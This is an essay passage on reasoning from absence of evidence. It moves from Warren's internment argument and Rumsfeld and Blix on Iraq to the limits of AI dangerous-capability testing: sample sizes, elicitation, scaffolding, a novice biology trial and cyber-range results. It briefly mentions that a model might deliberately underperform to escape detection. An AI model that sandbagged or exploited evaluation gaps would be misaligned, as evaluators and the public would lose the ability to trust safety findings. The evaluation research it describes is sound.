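Warren's inference may have felt convincing because part of it is correct. If there were plotters, the quiet weeks made it more likely that they were patient. Suppose an official starts with a 5 per cent probability of a plot that is waiting for a date, a 5 per cent probability of a plot whose members would strike as soon as they could, and a 90 per cent probability of no plot. Suppose also that the impatient plotters had a 50 per cent chance of acting by late February. After the quiet weeks, the probability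 of the patient plot rises from 5 to 5.1 per cent, but the probability of the impatient one falls to 2.6 per cent, so the probability of any plot falls from 10 to 7.7 per cent. The quiet weeks do not favor a patient plot over no plot, because no attack would be expected by then in either case.

Warren's reasoning works only if sabotage was less likely with a plot than without one. That could be true if individuals acting alone would normally have committed some sabotage and the plotters were holding them back. Warren told the committee that Japanese organisations largely controlled their members' actions, but he also needed a reason to expect sabotage from people who belonged to no plot.

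His positive evidence had a similar weakness. Warren had maps showing Japanese farms beside airfields, aircraft factories, railways and power lines, and he thought there were too many to be a coincidence. A congressman asked whether the owners might simply have been shrewd investors. Warren said that was possible but he doubted it. The historian Masakazu Iwata, quoted in the *Los Angeles Times*, later described the land as worthless acres that white people did not want. If Japanese farmers would have ended up on such land anyway, the maps had a high false alarm probability and were weak evidence. The government went on to intern about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them American citizens.

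### Rumsfeld, Blix and Iraq

Accounts disagree about the occasion of Rumsfeld's remark. Stephens dates it to 6 June 2002 in Brussels and presents it as a comment on the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The date matches Rumsfeld's fullest version, but he cannot have been commenting on the inspectors' failure, because they had left Iraq in 1998 and were only starting work again when the Department of Defense held its briefing on 3 December 2002.

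CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002) records that he had also used the saying four months earlier, on 12 February. A reporter mentioned reports that there was no evidence of a direct link between Baghdad and terrorist groups, and asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with such weapons. Rumsfeld answered with his well-known remarks about "unknown unknowns". When another reporter objected that this did not answer the question, Rumsfeld said he could have replied that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, "or vice versa".

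In Brussels he gave a proper argument. According to NATO's transcript of the *Press Conference* (2002), he had gone back over intelligence about important countries and found that agencies had often learned of significant events years after they happened, in some cases up to 13 years. That is a good reason to think that d was low and that a lack of reports therefore meant little. But it could not support his claim, later in the same press conference, that Iraq had a biological weapons programme "without question", which needed other evidence.

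Rumsfeld also argued from the stakes. His slides for the NATO ministers that day, *Taking Decisions Based on Imperfect Information* (2002), include the line that absolute proof cannot be a precondition for action. That is true, and it is why people buy fire insurance. But the case for acting still depends on how probable the threat is and what the action would cost. Dick Cheney, then vice-president, went further. Foreign Policy in Focus quotes him as saying that a 1 per cent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty. Under that rule, if somebody initially thought the threat 50 per cent likely, a failed search could change the response only if its detection probability was above about 0.99.

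Once the inspectors were back, they were more likely to find any weapons that existed. Hans Blix, who led them, wrote afterwards that several countries, including the United States, had suggested sites to inspect, and that his teams found no prohibited activity at any they visited. These were supposedly the best sites the intelligence agencies could offer. "If this was the best, what was the rest?" Blix asked. He wondered how anyone could be completely certain that the weapons existed yet know nothing about where they were.

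If each of ten such sites had a 20 per cent chance of revealing Iraq's weapons, assuming they existed, ten independent failures would cut the odds that they existed by a factor of about nine. But the failures may not have been independent. If Iraqi officials were moving everything before the inspectors arrived, the failures were weak evidence that the weapons did not exist. If the tips all came from the same bad sources, the inspections were also a weaker search than they seemed, but the failures discredited the sources and so weakened the original case for the weapons. Blix allowed that the agencies might have had other solid intelligence that they had not shared with him.

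Rumsfeld instead said at a briefing on 15 January 2003 that the inspectors' failure to find new evidence could itself be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2003). This resembles Warren's inference, but his wording is more defensible because "not cooperating" is a narrower charge than "armed". Finding nothing was evidence for well-hidden weapons over badly hidden ones, but not over no weapons at all. At the same briefing he argued that inspectors had never succeeded by "peeking under every rock", only by talking to defectors and others who knew where to look. If so, d was low and the empty sites were poor evidence either way. He could fairly have used that argument to dismiss Blix's results, but not to count them as support for his own view.

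When the film-maker Errol Morris later put Rumsfeld's argument to Martin Rees, whom *Project Cyclops* had credited with the saying, Rees called it "a fairly obvious comment". The argument was also little help with the decision governments faced in early 2003, which The Nation's *Letter From Ground Zero* describes as whether to give the inspectors more time to resolve the doubt. With more time, the inspectors could have visited more sites and held more interviews, giving them a better chance of finding any weapons that were there. The invasion began in March, after less than four months of inspections. American-led teams then searched the country for well over a year and found no stockpiles.

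## What it means when tests find no dangerous capability in an AI model

Before releasing a new AI model, developers usually test whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. Some governments run their own tests. When a model fails at such a task, evaluators often cite the saying. *Limitations*, a section of the online textbook *AI Safety Atlas*, puts it first among the challenges of testing AI. One success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not do so under the conditions tested. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, seemed unable to play the video game Minecraft until researchers connected it to the game through better software.

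Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) makes the same point about developers' tests of their own models. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that failing to identify a risk does not necessarily mean the risk is low, since testers with limited access or resources often miss faults.

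A test that finds no dangerous capability does not prove that a model is safe. How much the result should lower concern depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the test would find the capability if the model had it. That chance depends on how many attempts the testers made, how closely the task matches the real danger, and how good the elicitation was (the effort to get the model to show its full ability). A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case even a well-designed test could miss the capability.

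### How many attempts are enough?

Suppose a model fails a hacking task ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is 26 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent level the testers can exclude only success rates above 26 per cent. After n failures in a row, the upper bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Once n is more than about 30, this is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After a hundred failures the bound is about 3 per cent, and testers need 299 to bring it below 1 per cent.

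Even a low success rate can be dangerous if an attacker loses little by failing. After 100 failures, the testers cannot exclude a success rate just under 3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, turn this reasoning into a formal test. The testers choose a threshold, such as a 1 per cent success rate, and assume that the model reaches it. They may call the capability absent only if the results contradict that assumption. "Absent" therefore means "below the threshold", and testers can still reach that conclusion if the model succeeds once, but they need more attempts. For a 1 per cent threshold, they would need 473 attempts instead of 299.

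Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose that testers update a likelihood ratio after every attempt and stop once it is decisive. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40 per cent fewer attempts on average than fixing the number in advance. Testing for several capabilities requires more attempts, because each test is another chance to pass a dangerous model by mistake. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent error rate by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities, testers would need 528 attempts at each, all without a success, to conclude that the model's success rate is below 1 per cent. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few attempts to support the accompanying policy claims.

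For very rare behaviour, the number of test prompts needed becomes impractical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a worrying model with one that gives harmful answers half as often. If the worrying model gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts, finding none in 520 prompts divides the odds that the testers have the worrying model by about 14. If it does so once in 1,000 prompts, the same result divides the odds by only about 1.3, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms, testers should stop asking for bigger sets of prompts and look for other kinds of evidence.

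### Elicitation and the choice of task

An upper bound of this kind covers only the conditions that the testers sampled. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a computer security benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A team called Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work into steps. With it, the model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Thousands more attempts with the original set-up would have measured the 5 per cent more precisely, but would not have shown what the model could do with better scaffolding.

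The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has written a checklist to make elicitation more consistent. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends measuring a baseline, running a pilot study and fixing glaring failures before drawing conclusions. Its techniques include prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. According to AISI, such methods can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the computing power for training. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", so two competent teams could get different results from the same model.

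How much elicitation is enough depends on whom the testers are worried about. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes dangerous-capability tests as assessing what a model could enable a particular actor to do. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers need only get more out of the model than an attacker could, even if they don't find its absolute limit. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on the dangerous task. They lose most of these advantages if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it for anyone to modify. If testers worry that a model might act on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, and Barnett and Thiergart think nobody yet knows how to show that the elicitation was good enough.

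The test task can also be the wrong one. Nobody can safely check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so testers use substitutes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's failure on a substitute is reassuring only if the model would need to pass it to do the dangerous task. A model that failed the exam might still help an amateur by looking at a photograph of an experiment and spotting what had gone wrong. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend such assumptions.

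### A trial with laboratory novices

A more realistic substitute is to put people in a laboratory and see whether AI helps them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, with the models' safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

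The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval includes the effect the trial was designed to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, a ratio of about 2.1. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent, a ratio of 2.25. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. So the main result does not rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances.

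The results do exclude a large effect in absolute terms. With 4 successes out of 77, the true completion rate with AI is unlikely to be above about 13 per cent, far below the 27 or 40 per cent that people had expected. A gain of more than about 7 percentage points over the internet alone is also hard to reconcile with the data. The models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. But the results are compatible with a rise from 5 to 10 per cent, which would double the expected number of successes among people who tried.

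The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is about 86 per cent. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) This estimate uses more of the data, but it assumes that success at one task is informative about the others, and they decided to fit the model only after seeing the data.

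Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That wording is fair if "substantially" means tens of percentage points, but a reader could easily take it to rule out a doubling. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task, a weakness that newer and more specialised systems may not share.

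### One model's failure and the next model's success

Negative findings can go out of date within a single generation of models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is the institute's hardest so far. AISI had planted a weakness in its earlier networks for models to find. It planted none in Zero Energy, which followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

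OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into the network, which AISI had spent five months building. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, at a median cost of $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, 12 successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78 per cent under those conditions. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

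The two later models' successes make GPT-5.6 Sol's failure more informative about GPT-5.6 Sol. The network had no planted weakness, so the older model might have failed only because there was no way in. The later models showed that a way in existed and that the test could register a success. The older model's failure did not show that AI in general was unable to break into a well-defended network, since the next model did so. AISI had switched off the later models' safeguards, and a misconfiguration gave them extra access at the start, so the results do not show how the public versions would fare against a real company.

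Developers often hope that weaker, "precursor" abilities will appear early enough to give warning. There was some warning in this case, because in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into an easier, weakly defended AISI network, about seven months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can rely on such a gap, because the precursor and the dangerous ability might arrive together.

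### When a failed test should lower concern

Barnett and Thiergart go further than the *AI Safety Atlas*. They argue that a test that finds no sign of an ability cannot prove the ability absent and, on its own, is not even strong evidence of absence, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything the model can do. Strevens argues similarly that a failed fossil dig settles little because nobody agrees how likely a dig is to find fossils that are there. Both conclusions are too strong where investigators can narrow the disagreement about the chance of detection.

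A negative result is more convincing when the model fails by a wide margin. If a model fails even at the easy parts of a dangerous task, better scaffolding would have to make an enormous difference for it to manage the whole task. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But it still says developers should demonstrate a large margin, because it is hard to rule out that later additions, such as better scaffolding, will make an AI system dangerous. AISI considers negative tests a good argument that a system is safe if its ability is low enough and the testers explain why their elicitation was adequate. It has less confidence in the argument as a model's scores approach the danger threshold. This is reasonable, but people most want to use the argument for the most capable models, and it is weakest for those.

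One well-aimed search can also provide as much evidence as many casual ones. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that would expose 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the dangerous behaviour appears once in 1,000 prompts, testers would need a fixed set of about 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds as much.

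A test's failure to find dangerous abilities in a model is not itself a sign of danger. Some people respond to every such result by saying that the abilities must be well hidden, which repeats Earl Warren's mistake about the missing sabotage. The test may have been too weak to find them, but then its result is uninformative, and the reasons for suspecting them have to come from elsewhere, such as a similar model that has shown them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes catastrophic risk seriously, says of the limits of testing: "They create uncertainty; they do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists."

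### "Did not find", "cannot rule out" and "ruled out"

The wording of a negative finding affects how likely later evidence is to contradict it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model's hacking skills, concludes that the abilities its testers observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI found that the same model could break into the Zero Energy network every time. The two findings are compatible, partly because "fully hardened" may describe a tougher target than AISI's network, and partly because Irregular reported only what its testers had observed. A claim that GPT-6 Astra cannot attack hardened targets would have been much more likely to be proved wrong.

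Developers reverse the burden of proof when they act because tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that its preliminary test results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". OpenAI uses "Critical" for a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Acting before harm is proven is the caution that the statisticians Altman and Bland wanted for possible public dangers.

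The phrase "cannot rule out" is less useful for describing the evidence. No finite number of failures brings the upper bound to zero, so a developer could truthfully use the phrase about a model that had nearly passed every test or one that nobody had tested properly. OpenAI's statement is informative mainly because it adds that the model performed strongly.

A claim that a capability has been "ruled out" needs a threshold and a description of the search. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't say how they were elicited is only a claim about one testing configuration, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* says developers should publish those conditions with their results. For example, a developer might write that a model failed all 300 independent attempts at a task with a named set of tools and a stated budget, so its success rate under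 those conditions is probably below 1 per cent. Readers could then judge whether an attacker would have better tools, more money or more time.
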